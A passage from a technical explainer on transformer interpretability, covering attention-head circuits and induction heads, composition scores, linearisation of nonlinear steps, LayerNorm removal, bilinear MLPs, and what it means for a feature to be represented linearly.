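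Other parts of the model can only partly fix this. The direct path could make "bay" less likely after "in", but it would do so whether or not "keep" appeared in the text. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors among the large entries of these matrices, and they consider them a probable side effect of a trade-off that benefits the model overall. They did not measure how much the errors reduced prediction accuracy.

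With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each head has two matrices with about 2.5 billion entries each. A researcher can look up any entry but can't keep a whole matrix in mind. A single entry can also mislead. A head may have a weight of zero for some token because another head already performs the same function, and attention scores for different current tokens are not directly comparable.

### Positive eigenvalues as a sign of copying

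These matrices are large, so it is useful to summarise them, and copying is a natural property to look for. An eigenvector of a matrix M is a nonzero vector v that M only scales, so that Mv = λv, and the number λ is its eigenvalue. If M is a head's W_U W_OV W_E and λ is positive, some weighted combination of tokens raises its own logits. For instance, a group of plural words might all raise one another's logits. Random matrices tend to have as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones. Elhage and colleagues counted 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model as copying heads because their eigenvalues were positive enough, and reading the matrices' entries gave the same impression.

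Computing this takes little work, despite the size of the matrices. AB and BA have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so one can reorder the factors and find the eigenvalues of a 64 × 64 matrix.

But a head whose eigenvalues are all positive may still not copy every token. For example, with a vocabulary of two tokens, the matrix with rows (−1, −2) and (3, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2. When the head attends to the first token, (1, 0), it adds (−1, 3) to the logits, which lowers that token's own logit. This is possible because the eigenvectors, (1, −1) and (2, −3), are far from perpendicular. Each diagonal entry of the matrix is one token's effect on its own logit, and the eigenvalues add up to the sum of these entries, here −1 + 4 = 3. So if the eigenvalues are all positive, tokens raise their own logits on average.

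It is also unclear exactly what should count as copying. In somewhat larger models, Elhage and colleagues saw heads that copy the gender, number or tense of nearby words rather than the words themselves. This helps the model choose the right pronouns and verb forms.

### Three kinds of composition

In a transformer with two attention layers, a head in the second layer can read what a head in the first layer wrote. In query-composition (Q-composition), the earlier head's output affects the later head's queries. In key-composition (K-composition) it affects the keys, and in value-composition (V-composition) it affects the values.

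Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, while V-composition changes what information it moves. In V-composition, the two heads act like a single extra head with attention pattern A²A¹ and OV matrix W_OV² W_OV¹, where the superscripts mark the layers. For example, if both heads attend to the previous token, this "virtual head" moves information from two tokens back.

Elhage and colleagues measured K-composition with the score

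‖W_QK² W_OV¹‖ / (‖W_QK²‖ ‖W_OV¹‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For Q-composition, W_QK² is transposed, and for V-composition W_OV² takes its place. Like virtual weights, the score is zero when the later head reads nothing that the earlier one can write. Unrelated matrices still overlap a little by chance, by about 1/√768 ≈ 0.04 in a 768-dimensional stream, so they subtracted the average score of random matrices of the same shapes.

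"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" originally included a figure showing significant composition of only one kind in its two-layer model, K-composition between a single first-layer head and some second-layer heads. A later correction traced an error in this figure to code that reordered the matrices in the product, which is allowed when computing eigenvalues but not when computing a Frobenius norm. The corrected figure kept the original K-composition but showed more composition elsewhere, including two second-layer heads that also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

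A separate experiment tested whether V-composition mattered in total, even if no single pair of heads stood out. The experiment froze the attention patterns and reran the model with every path through the OV circuits of any two heads removed. Removing these paths had a fairly small effect on the loss.

### An induction head, step by step

The second-layer heads involved in K-composition were induction heads. When the current token has appeared before, an induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence and raises that token's logit. For example, after "A B … A", it predicts "B".

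A stream with four coordinates is enough to show how this works. The first two coordinates record whether the current token is A or B, and the last two start at zero. The input is a start token, whose vector is zero, followed by "A B A".

1. The embeddings are (1, 0, 0, 0) for A and (0, 1, 0, 0) for B.
2. A first-layer head attends to the previous token and copies its first two coordinates into the last two coordinates of the current position. The stream at B becomes (0, 1, 1, 0), which records that the current token is B and the previous one was A. The stream at the final A becomes (1, 0, 0, 1).
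3. A second-layer head computes its queries from the first two coordinates, multiplied by 10, and its keys from the last two. The query at the final A is (10, 0). The keys for the three tokens are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the scores are 0, 10 and 0. After softmax, almost all the attention goes to B.
4. The second-layer head's OV circuit reads the first two coordinates at B and raises the logit for B.

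The key at B comes entirely from what the first-layer head wrote there, so this is K-composition. The second head's attention pattern shows that the head attends to B, but not that it depends on the first head to do so.

If the mechanism is right, the second head's OV circuit should copy, and its QK circuit, applied to what the first head writes, should match a token with itself. Both matrices should therefore have mostly positive eigenvalues, and Elhage and colleagues found that all the induction heads were at the extreme positive end on both measures. They had picked out these heads for their high K-composition scores, which do not guarantee positive eigenvalues, so the eigenvalues were a real test of the mechanism.

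They also tested the heads on a sequence of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary and repeated three times. Knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help here, so a skip-trigram head has little information to use. The induction heads still attended to the token that came after the current token's earlier occurrence. They therefore do not need familiar word pairs, and the eigenvalues support the proposed explanation of how they find the right position.

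### Singular vectors and low-rank channels

Elhage and colleagues saw similar induction heads in large models but expected attention circuits to explain only a small part of such models, because MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. The composition score also works less well outside small models. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) applied it to GPT-2 small and found that pairs of heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

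They solved this by splitting each head's matrices with the singular value decomposition, which expresses any matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces. Each piece reads along one direction, scales the result by a number called a singular value, and writes along one direction. The directions that different pieces read are perpendicular to one another, and so are the directions they write. The toy's W_QK splits into two pieces with singular value 1. One reads (0, 0, 1) and writes (1, 0, 0), and the other reads (1, 0, 0) and writes (0, 1, 0). Each matrix in a GPT-2 small head has at most 64 pieces. Because the decomposition applies to the whole product, changing the coordinates inside the head doesn't affect it.

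Merullo and colleagues studied prompts such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", where the model should answer "Mary". Earlier research had found that a "mover head" copies a name from the context and that several "inhibition heads" stop it from attending to "John". Splitting the inhibition heads' matrices into pieces revealed a connection to the mover head that was not visible in the full matrices. In one inhibition head, a single piece's score with the mover head was five standard deviations above the average for that inhibition head's pieces.

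They then edited the weights to check that these pieces matter. They measured the mover head's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". Removing the best-scoring piece from one inhibition head usually lowered this difference by 7 to 14%, although the effect was weak for one of the four heads. Keeping only the best-scoring piece of every inhibition head lowered the difference from about 0.7 to 0.3, while keeping only the piece with the largest singular value lowered it to 0.04. The strongest direction in a head is therefore not necessarily the one that another head uses.

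The signal encoded position, since moving an inhibition head's output along this one direction shifted the mover head's attention away from either the first name or the second, whichever name was there. For longer lists, Merullo and colleagues used three such directions, and different regions of this three-dimensional space directed the mover head's attention to different items. The regions began to break up at about nine or ten items, which may help explain why GPT-2 small does worse on long lists.

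Other connections were less simple. A head that detects repeated tokens was connected to the inhibition heads through two pieces, and no piece stood out in the K-composition between a previous-token head and an induction head. The method worked best where earlier research had already identified the heads. Pythia-160M also had an inhibition head that relied mainly on one piece, but Merullo and colleagues could not compute Q- and K-composition scores for models with RoPE, which have no single QK matrix.

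### Attention scores as sums over features

More recent research splits the activations instead of the weights. Suppose a learned dictionary approximates the stream at the current position as a sum of feature directions fᵢ with strengths aᵢ, and the stream at the attended position as a sum of directions gⱼ with strengths bⱼ. Because the score is bilinear, it is approximately

Σᵢⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (fᵢᵀ W_QK gⱼ)

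plus terms for biases and for whatever the dictionary leaves out. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) separates the part in brackets, which the weights fix in advance, from the strengths, which depend on the input.

Kamath and colleagues used such sums to study induction in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Earlier heads moved information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", where a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle became active. At the second "Aunt", the relevant heads' queries matched this feature. When the researchers removed it from the keys, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. The mechanism is the same as in the two-layer model, except that it matches a meaning instead of a token. The researchers had to intervene on 3 to 10% of all heads, probably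 because later heads compensated. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, fewer than half as many were enough.

They also found that the eigenvalues of the QK matrix, W_QK, help distinguish two kinds of head in Haiku. Some heads attend when two pieces of information fit together, such as "banana" and "yellow", and their eigenvalues were mostly positive. Others attend when the two clash, such as "banana" and "red", and their eigenvalues were mostly negative.

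Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found in *HeadVis* that early-layer induction heads often copy literally, while middle-layer heads in the same model match more loosely. In a poem, one head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". Its QK circuit matched the vowel sound, and its OV circuit copied the line break, as in ordinary induction.

They found another head that attends from a country's name to a city outside that country. In 98% of 185 test sentences that listed four of a country's cities and one foreign city, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the country's own. The cosine between countries and their own cities averaged +0.17 in the residual stream but −0.47 between the head's queries and keys. By Yao and colleagues' argument, the size of the second figure depends on the coordinates inside the head, but the sign of each dot product,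 which is what matters here, does not.

Other methods do not need a dictionary of activations. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds interacting features in the space of queries and keys without training a probe either. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the query and key weights into subcomponents and puts the RoPE rotation between each pair of query and key subcomponents, so the method also works for heads whose QK matrix changes with distance.

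Explaining individual attention scores still does not give a rule for what a head does. One head that Luger and colleagues examined had three unrelated functions, including linking the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The feature interactions suggested that it did this for every year from 1000 to 1999, but in tests it attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

Another head selects the correct option in multiple-choice questions, but it also seems to pick out relevant content in many other kinds of text. Luger and colleagues think these are probably a single behaviour, although they have no description precise enough to test. The head's key matrix gives similar keys to features that are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream. A head's circuits can use as many independent directions as the head has dimensions, whereas an MLP neuron writes along only one. Luger and colleagues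 suspect that some heads cannot be broken into rank-1 heads without losing accuracy, and researchers have little experience interpreting anything of such high rank.

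## What the nonlinear steps do to a linear description

We can write every nonlinear step in a transformer as a multiplication by numbers that depend on the input. Normalisation multiplies a vector by one over its norm, an attention head multiplies values by attention weights, and an activation function multiplies each neuron's input by a gate. If we record these numbers during one run, hold them fixed and ignore constants, only linear operations remain. The output is then A(x)x, where the matrix A(x) depends on the input x.

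Calling a transformer nearly linear can mean two things. It can mean that a matrix A(x), specific to the input x, reproduces the output for that input, which is true of almost any transformer, trained or not. It can also mean that one fixed matrix gives roughly the right output for many inputs. Whether this is true depends on what the model has learned, and measurements of it vary widely from layer to layer.

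### A new matrix for each input

The function f(x) = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ + x₂) has two neurons. ReLU multiplies positive numbers by 1 and negative numbers by 0, so a neuron's gate is open when its input is positive and closed when its input is negative. A(x), which here has a single row, is the sum of the weights of the neurons with open gates.

| Input | 2x₁ − x₂ | −x₁ + x₂ | A(x) | f(x) |
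|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 3 | −1 | (2, −1) | 3 |
| (1, 3) | −1 | 2 | (−1, 1) | 2 |
| (3, 4) | 2 | 1 | (1, 0) | 3 |

The input (3, 4) is the sum of (2, 1) and (1, 3). A linear function would give 3 + 2 = 5 there, but f gives 3. Both gates are open at (3, 4), so f applies a different matrix there than it does at (2, 1) or (1, 3).

With ReLU, the matrix stays the same throughout a region of inputs. The row (2, −1) also gives the right output at (4, 2) and (5, 1), because the same gate is open. The multipliers in softmax, normalisation and smooth activation functions vary continuously with the input, so even a tiny change to a transformer's input generally changes the matrix.

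### Fixed gates and the Jacobian

The matrix A(x) can differ from the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how the output responds to small changes in the input. For a ReLU network without constants, the two are equal except at points where a gate is about to switch. Everywhere else, a small enough change in the input switches no gates, so gate switching adds nothing to the derivative.

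Holding the gate fixed and taking the derivative give different slopes for Swish, a smooth activation function that multiplies x by a gate, sigmoid(x), which lies between 0 and 1. At x = 2 the gate is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. Holding the gate fixed gives a slope of 0.88, which reproduces the output because 0.88 × 2 = 1.76. The derivative is 1.09, because increasing x also increases the gate, and 1.09 × 2 = 2.18 does not match the output. But the derivative gives better estimates of changes in the output. Moving from 2 to 2.1 raises the output by 0.109, which matches the derivative, while holding the gate fixed gives 0.088.

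The difference is more extreme for RMSNorm. Doubling its input leaves the output unchanged, so the derivative along the input's own direction is zero. Multiplying the Jacobian by the input therefore always gives the zero vector, whereas dividing the input by its recorded norm gives the exact output.

### Whole models as one matrix per token

In *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, James Golden treated all the gates, attention weights and norms as constants while computing the derivatives of several open-weight models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, the largest with 14 billion parameters. He calls the result the "detached" Jacobian, which consists of one matrix per input token. Multiplying each token's embedding by its matrix and adding the results gives the vector from which the model predicts the next token.

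The relative error of this reconstruction was below 10⁻¹³ in 64-bit arithmetic, whereas the ordinary Jacobian gave a result far from the correct output. Golden also found that a few singular vectors dominated each matrix. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicted "most". The matrices' leading input directions were close to the embeddings of tokens such as "bridge" and "Marin", and their leading output directions corresponded to possible continuations such as "most" and "first".

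An error this small is easy to achieve for a single input. For any nonzero input x and any output y, the matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖² maps x to y exactly, and we can write it down without looking inside the network. Golden derived his matrices from the model's weights, so they contain more information than this one, but we can't tell that from the size of the error. The small error mainly confirms that he fixed all the nonlinear steps correctly.

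Fixing the multipliers also requires choosing what to freeze when the network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. For example, the product x₁x₂ is 6 at (2, 3). Freezing x₂ gives the row (3, 0) and freezing x₁ gives the row (0, 2), and multiplying either row by the input gives 6. Golden follows the usual convention of freezing the attention weights and keeping the values as variables, but other choices can reproduce the same output exactly.

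A more serious objection is that a matrix for one input does not explain how the network produced it. For the function f, the row (2, −1) gives the output at (2, 1) but leaves out the rule that opened one gate and closed the other. In a language model, A(x) already reflects where the model attended and which neurons were active. How the model determined these may be most of what a researcher wants to understand. Golden acknowledges that each matrix is accurate only at its own input and must be recomputed for every new sequence. He argues that failure at nearby points matters less for language models because their inputs are always embeddings of actual tokens, but changing a single token also changes the matrix.

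He computed one matrix at an intermediate layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", applied it to the embeddings of new prompts, and mixed the result into the layer's activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco". These are pilot results on a few prompts. A matrix dominated by one singular value produces outputs in nearly the same direction whatever the input, so this may be little different from adding a fixed vector.

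Freezing is still useful for tracing where a particular output came from. Path expansions use frozen attention patterns, and attribution graphs also rely on freezing to trace an output back through learned features.

### Folding and fixing normalisation

Normalisation is the easiest nonlinear step to simplify, because only one part of it is nonlinear. Heimersheim (2024) explains in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* that one can fold the mean subtraction, gains and constants into the neighbouring matrices without changing the model's output. Suppose the gains are (2, 1), the added constants are (0, 1), and the next matrix has the row (1, 3). Applied to a rescaled vector (z₁, z₂), these give 1·2z₁ + 3·(z₂ + 1) = 2z₁ + 3z₂ + 3. A row (2, 3) with a constant of 3 gives the same result in one step. After folding, LayerNorm and RMSNorm both reduce to division by a single number.

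Researchers often hold this number fixed at its recorded value, as in direct logit attribution. A component's contribution can then differ from the effect of removing it, because removing it changes the norm. In the toy model, direct logit attribution attributes 1.63 of the 2.45 logit difference to the MLP layer, but removing that layer's output left the difference unchanged.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compared each attention head's direct logit attribution in GPT-2 small with the change in the correct token's logit after subtracting the head's output from the final residual stream. Averaged over 1,000 sequences, the two differed by 49% of the average size of the effect, with a wide confidence interval of 30 to 66%. Direct logit attribution exactly describes a head's contribution to the sum, but it can be a poor estimate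 of the effect of ablating the head, even before counting the resulting changes in later layers.

### Training a model to do without normalisation

A more drastic approach is to replace the norm with the same constant for every token, which makes the whole step affine. Heimersheim tried this because the norm varies little between most tokens in GPT-2, apart from the first token and the marker that separates documents. Replacing all the norms at once broke GPT-2 small: its loss (the average negative log-probability of the correct next token) rose above 20 or became undefined, compared with about 3 for the intact model.

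The model recovered when Heimersheim replaced the norms one at a time and kept training it in between. He started with the norms before the MLP layers, then replaced those before the queries and keys, then the values, and finally the unembedding. This took about 500 million tokens and two hours on one GPU. The resulting model had a loss of 3.000 on web text, compared with 2.966 for a control fine-tuned the same way with LayerNorm intact. On The Pile, a more varied collection of text, the losses were 2.900 and 2.850. Heimersheim roughly estimates that a gap of 0.05 is equivalent to shrinking the model from 117 million to 93 million parameters. He does not expect developers to remove normalisation from production models.

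Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. They added a training penalty that kept the norms similar across token positions, because an earlier version without it did not scale. On a filtered version of The Pile, the loss was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best model with LayerNorm. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) reports losses in the same range for GPT-2 models that keep only the final normalisation.

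Removing LayerNorm can cause serious failures that the median loss does not show. On the unfiltered Pile, the largest model without LayerNorm had a mean loss of 130, compared with 2.44 for the original, but its median loss was only slightly higher (1.09 instead of 1.01). Baroni and colleagues attribute the high mean to a few sequences on which the model was extremely overconfident.

They conclude that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". Their experiments support a narrower claim, that GPT-2 can learn to predict text almost as well without it. The original model does depend on LayerNorm, since freezing all the norms without further training breaks the model. Removing LayerNorm also changed how the models worked, and all of them became more confident. Earlier research had identified "confidence neurons" in the last MLP layer, which write long vectors that affect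 all logits about equally. These vectors barely change the prediction directly, but they increase the norm of the residual stream, so normalisation shrinks everything else in it and the model becomes less confident. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing the activations of three such neurons with their averages increased the loss in the original model but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm.

Removing LayerNorm also changed the norm of the first token's vector. In the original GPT-2 Medium it reaches about 3,600, nearly ten times that of other tokens, but without LayerNorm it stayed between about 300 and 500. Conclusions about a model without normalisation may therefore not hold for the original, as Heimersheim also cautions.

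In models without LayerNorm, direct logit attribution exactly matches the effect of removing a component. Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a different prompt and measures the effect on the output. Attribution patching estimates that effect from derivatives, which takes much less computation but can be inaccurate. Researchers had often blamed the errors on normalisation, because its derivative is zero along the residual stream's own direction. But on 480 prompts, Baroni and colleagues found the estimates no more accurate without LayerNorm, so the other nonlinear steps are probably responsible.

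### MLP layers without an activation function

Activation functions are harder to remove from a trained model, but one can train a model without them. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, studied bilinear MLPs, which multiply two linear readouts as SwiGLU does but leave out the activation function. Such a layer computes

P(Wx ⊙ Vx)

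where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry and W, V and P are matrices. The layer is still nonlinear, since doubling the input multiplies the output by four. But each output is a weighted sum of products of two input entries, and the weights are the same for every input.

The output along any direction u is therefore xᵀQx, where Q is a matrix that depends only on u and the layer's weights. We can also choose Q to be symmetric, because swapping the two copies of x gives the same number. A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues λᵢ and perpendicular eigenvectors vᵢ, which we can scale to length one. The output then becomes

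Σᵢ λᵢ (vᵢ · x)²

Each eigenvector contributes separately, with no interactions between them.

One bilinear neuron can compute exclusive-or. If the rows of W and V are both (1, −1), the neuron computes (x − y)², which is 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 when the inputs are equal. Its matrix Q has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and its eigenvalues are 2 and 0. The eigenvector with eigenvalue 2 is (1, −1)/√2, and it contributes 2·((x − y)/√2)² = (x − y)², which is the neuron's full output. This eigenvector and its eigenvalue therefore describe the computation for every input, whereas the ReLU network needed different matrices at (1, 0) and (0, 1).

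Pearce and colleagues first applied this decomposition to small networks that classify handwritten digits. They took each digit's output direction as u and found that only a few eigenvalues were far from zero. For the digit 5, the first two eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues responded to the horizontal stroke at the top, and the next two to the bottom of the digit. Keeping a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. The leading eigenvectors were also similar between training runs, with cosines of 0.8 to 0.9. In networks trained without regularisation, the leading eigenvectors picked out isolated pixels at the edges, a sign of overfitting that could be seen without running the network on any data.

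They also tested the method on a puzzle that other researchers had solved for a conventional network by combining several methods and studying the data. That network had learned to label an image "true" if it resembled either a particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. In a bilinear network trained on the same task, the weights had one large eigenvalue, and its eigenvector v was the target picture. The negative also counts because the eigenvector contributes to the output through (v · x)², which is the same for x and −x.

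Pearce and colleagues then studied small language models by combining the weights with features from learned dictionaries. They found a circuit that reverses the sentiment of the predicted next token after "not". A few eigenvectors also approximated many of the output features well.

In language models, bilinear layers do better than ReLU layers and slightly worse than SwiGLU, and Pearce and colleagues found no difference in loss for the same training time. The main limitation is that developers have to choose them before training. Most current models use SwiGLU or something similar, whose activation function rules out an exact decomposition. Stacking layers also complicates the polynomial, because two bilinear layers in a row produce products of four input entries, and the attention and normalisation between them remain nonlinear. For existing models, transcoders can instead replace an MLP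 layer with a learned approximation that is easier to interpret.

### How a linearity score can reach 0.99

None of these methods requires a trained model to behave like one fixed matrix. In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) tested whether individual layers do. They collected the residual stream vectors before and after a layer, subtracted each set's average, scaled both sets to the same total size, and found the matrix that best maps the first set to the second. Their linearity score is 1 minus the remaining squared error, so it is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 if the matrix doesn't help. In GPT, Llama, OPT, BLOOM and other decoder models, the scores were close to 1, typically around 0.99.

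This does not show that the layers are linear, because most of the stream after a layer is the stream from before it. Suppose a layer adds vectors one tenth as long as those already in the stream, and no linear map can predict anything about what it adds. The identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, still predicts the result with a squared error of 0.01 out of a total of 1.01. The score is 0.99, even though the prediction includes nothing the layer computed.

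Razzhigaev and colleagues checked for this by subtracting the old stream to score only what each layer added, and the scores fell considerably. They also found that layers' outputs are small compared with the stream, which partly explains the original high scores. The title's claim is therefore misleading if it refers to the layers' own computations.

The score also averages over tokens. In some layers of OPT-1.3B, a few tokens had much larger errors than the rest. Razzhigaev and colleagues suggest that rare features on a few tokens may trigger strongly nonlinear processing that greatly affects the model's behaviour. They have not tested this directly, but such processing would be easy to miss in an average over all tokens.

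In *How to Dissect a Muppet*, Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022) avoided the carried-over term by fitting the MLP layers alone. They ran BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, on 10,000 sentences (about 900,000 tokens) from the European Parliament. For each layer, they fitted a linear regression from the MLP's standardised input to its standardised output. The regressions left between 30% and 60% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer. They take this as evidence that BERT actively uses the nonlinearity, although the share of variance left unexplained does not show how much that part affects predictions.

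### Replacing MLP layers with fitted matrices

To measure the effect on predictions, Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, fitted a matrix and a constant to each MLP layer on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, replaced the layer with them, and measured the model's perplexity on other text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. The following table shows how much replacing a single layer increased perplexity.

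| Model | Cheapest layer tested | Most expensive layer tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | +1.6% (layer 8) | +12.3% (layer 23) |
| GPT-2 Large | +0.38% (layer 5) | +3.7% (layer 31) |
| Pythia-160M | +8.6% (layer 5) | +117.9% (layer 2) |
| Pythia-410M | +3.1% (layer 12) | +28.6% (layer 6) |
| Pythia-1B | +7.4% (layer 6) | +31.7% (layer 2) |
| Pythia-2.8B | +1.9% (layer 10) | +513.2% (layer 0) |

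Any one layer of GPT-2 Large can be replaced with little loss. The same is true of the middle layers of Pythia-2.8B, but replacing its first layer makes the model useless. Balogh suspects the difference comes from the architecture, since Pythia runs attention and MLP in parallel and uses rotary position encoding, but he did not test this by changing one of these at a time.

Here again, a small average increase in loss can hide large increases on some tokens. At layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the replacement increased the median token's loss by only 0.003, but it added 0.45 or more for one token in twenty. It was also hard to predict which tokens needed the original layer. Balogh listed the words whose loss increased the most and tested the same words on other Wikipedia articles. The correlation between the two sets of increases was 0.04, so the need for nonlinearity seems to depend on context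 rather than on the word itself.

The effects of replacing single layers also underestimate the effect of replacing many at once. Replacing any one of layers 2 to 15 of GPT-2 Medium with a matrix increased perplexity by at most about 2.5%. If these increases simply compounded, replacing twelve of these layers would increase perplexity by at most 34%, but replacing twelve middle layers at once increased it by 246%. One likely reason is that each matrix was fitted to activations from the intact model, and the other replacements change those activations.

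Fine-tuning the rest of the model reduced the damage to 72%. When Balogh replaced layers one at a time and fine-tuned after each step, he could replace five without increasing perplexity on Wikipedia text. With more training, a model with four replaced layers did 10.2% better than the original, and he concludes that the nonlinear MLPs in these layers were "actively harmful".

Balogh's control makes this doubtful, because fine-tuning the unmodified model lowered perplexity by 14.8%, more than the 13.5% that the model with four replaced layers reached after further training. Only a version that could still mix in the original nonlinear layers did better than the control, at 17.3%. Perplexity on LAMBADA, a test based on fiction, rose by 38.6% in the 2,000-step run with four replaced layers and by 19.7% in the mixed version, which Balogh attributes to training on Wikipedia. The paper is a single-author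 preprint, and its models are small and several years old. None of them uses the gated MLPs common in current models, so the percentages may not hold for those models.

### Linear maps for factual relations

A computation that is nonlinear in general may still be close to linear on a restricted set of inputs. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) studies this for facts with the same relation, such as which instrument a musician plays. To complete "Miles Davis plays the", the model has to get from an activation at the end of "Miles Davis" to the answer "trumpet". The paper tests whether a single affine map can do this for every musician.

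Let s be the activation at the last token of the subject in an intermediate layer, and let F(s) be the final activation from which the model predicts the answer. Near one subject s₀,

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + W(s − s₀)

where W is the Jacobian at s₀. This equals Ws + b, with b = F(s₀) − Ws₀. Hernandez and colleagues averaged W and b over eight examples of the relation and applied them to new subjects. They call such a map a linear relational embedding. Averaging Jacobians underestimated how strongly the output changes, which they connect with normalisation, so they multiplied W by a constant greater than 1. They chose this constant once per model and the layer separately for each relation.

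The tests covered 47 relations, mostly on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and used only facts that the model already got right. In 48% of the relations, the map predicted the same first token as the model for a majority of subjects. It did better than a linear regression fitted to the same number of examples, a map that only adds a constant vector, and the same method applied to the subject's embedding. The last comparison suggests that the early layers have to add information about the subject to its activation before the map can work well.

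Other relations did not fit a linear description. GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies, but no linear method matched its answers in more than 6% of cases. The relations that fitted worst tended to have names of people or companies as answers. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that these relations may have too many possible answers for the model to encode linearly in one layer. How often the facts appear in the training data may matter too.

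A map could predict the answer without resembling anything the model does, so Hernandez and colleagues used the maps in reverse, to calculate what change to s should produce a different answer. For Miles Davis, they would calculate the change that turns "trumpet" into "guitar", add it to his activation, and let the model continue. For most relations, this worked more often than the map's direct predictions, and edits tended to succeed for the relations with accurate maps. This is good evidence that the model uses the same directions as these maps.

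The maps don't describe how the model identifies the relation. Each relation has its own W and b, which the researchers obtained from prompts that already expressed it. One matrix may work for every musician in "plays the instrument", but which matrix applies still depends on the words of the prompt. So the objection to Golden's matrices applies here too, although each matrix now covers many inputs instead of one.

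The maps can nevertheless recover facts that the model does not output. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then asked it to complete the same sentence again. The model's top prediction was correct for only 2% of the 11,891 prompts, but applying the relation's map to the activation at the last mention of the subject ("England" in this example) gave the correct answer for 54%.

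## What it means for a feature to be represented linearly

Hernandez and colleagues' relation maps outperformed several baselines, including one that only added a constant vector. The idea of linear representation became popular through this simpler kind of map, in research on word vectors before transformers existed. A word-vector model gives each word one fixed vector. In 2013, researchers noticed that the difference between the vectors for "woman" and "man" was close to that between "queen" and "king". This lets one answer "man is to woman as king is to what?" by computing woman − man + king and choosing the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the result.

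Word-vector analogies, the best-known example of linear structure, hold for only some relations. Lee and colleagues cite an accuracy of 75% for GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, on one set of analogies. On BATS, a larger and more varied test, its accuracy was below 30%.

### Displacements, readouts and sums

Yao and colleagues point out that researchers make several different claims when they call a feature linear. Three of them are:

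1. **Displacement.** Changing the feature and nothing else always moves the activation by about the same vector v. This is the claim behind word analogies.
2. **Readout.** There is a vector w and a constant b such that w · h + b gives the feature's value for every activation h. A linear probe tests this claim.
3. **Weighted sum.** Every activation is a constant plus x₁f₁ + x₂f₂ + …, where fᵢ is a fixed vector for feature i and xᵢ is the feature's strength on the current input.

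The third claim implies the first, because raising x₁ by one always adds f₁. It does not imply the second. Suppose three features have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The activation (1, 1) could mean that the third feature is present or that the first two are, so no readout can recover the third feature in every case. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) therefore treats linear readability as an additional requirement beyond linear representation.

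A linear readout of a feature doesn't guarantee that changing the feature always moves the activation by the same vector. Suppose the activation is (a, ac), where a is the feature and c is another variable. The first coordinate gives a exactly, but raising a from 0 to 1 moves the activation by (1, c), which depends on c.

Even when all three claims hold, the readout and the displacement can point in different directions. Suppose a feature of strength a adds a(1, 0), and an unrelated variable of strength c adds c(1, 1). The activation is their sum, (a + c, c). The dot product of the activation with the feature's own vector, (1, 0), is a + c. The readout (1, −1) gives (a + c) − c = a, because it is perpendicular to (1, 1), the direction in which c moves the activation.

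The readout vector is also unsuitable for changing the feature alone. Since (1, −1) = 2(1, 0) − (1, 1), adding it to the activation raises the feature by 2 and lowers the unrelated variable by 1. The readout vector and the feature's vector would point in the same direction if the unrelated variable's vector were perpendicular to the feature's.

### Which comparisons need an inner product

In mathematical terms, a displacement is a vector and a readout is a dual vector. Both are lists with one number per dimension, but they behave differently when the coordinates change. If we double the first coordinate of every activation in the example, the feature's displacement changes from (1, 0) to (2, 0). The readout has to change from (1, −1) to (0.5, −1) to give the same values as before. The dot product of the readout and the displacement is 1 in both versions, but the cosine between them falls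 from 0.71 to 0.45.

Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, no rule for turning readouts into displacements works in all coordinate systems, except the rule that turns every readout into zero. To turn readouts into displacements, one must first choose an inner product, which assigns a number to any two vectors and so defines lengths and angles. The ordinary dot product is one choice. Others have the form xᵀMy, where M is a symmetric matrix that makes xᵀMx positive for every nonzero x.

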